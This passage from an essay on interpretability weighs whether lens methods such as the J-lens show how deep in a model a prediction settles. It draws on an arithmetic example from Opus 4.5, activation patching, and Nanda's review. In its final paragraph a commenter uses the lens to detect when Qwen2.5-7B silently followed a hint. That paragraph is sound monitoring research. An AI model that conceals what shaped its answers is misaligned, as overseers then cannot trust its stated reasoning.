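Defenders of lens methods can reply that interventions have often confirmed what a lens showed. The best example is "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which Opus 4.5 completes with 49. On a scale where 100 is the last layer, the first intermediate result, 21, reached the top of the J-lens's ranking at around layer 71. The next, 42, followed about eight layers later, and 49 came first only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that the same layers causally affected the calculation. According to Nanda, the researchers also found matching layers when they estimated the directions for the numbers without a lens, using average differences between vectors.

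This comes close to meeting all three standards of evidence. The intermediate results are readable, the model uses them, and they appear in the order the calculation requires. It also confirms on a real model that steps that depend on earlier ones can take up successive layers, which is the main theoretical reason to expect harder predictions to settle later. But Gurnee and colleagues don't report whether the prediction settles sooner for a shorter sum such as "4 + 17 =", and the J-lens is poorly suited to measuring that.

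Other lenses have some causal support too. Patching confirmed that the set of multiple-choice options becomes fixed partway through a model. The directions that most influence the tuned lens also influence the model itself, and early exit has preserved most of a model's output in some cases. These results make it unreasonable to dismiss all lens readings as artefacts.

But each test confirms something narrower than the claim that settling depth measures difficulty. A successful early exit shows that the prediction didn't need the later layers, but not how many of the earlier layers it needed. Patching in a vector from the layer where "Paris" settles could show that the vector contains the answer, but the model might have computed it ten layers earlier. The layer-skipping experiments also suggest that a hard problem can depend on more layers without settling any later.

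In the successful tests, the researchers also had the advantage of knowing which intermediate results to look for. Nanda distinguishes between finding a model's variables and finding the algorithm that turns one variable into the next. The J-lens can find variables, such as "spider" and then "8", but researchers have to intervene on the model to work out how it gets from one to the other. Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and to show others that aren't there.

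A commenter on his review tested the J-lens without such prior knowledge, using it to detect when Qwen2.5-7B had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 on new examples, and a method based only on which words appeared in the transcript scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the minimum the commenter had set in advance for a meaningful improvement.
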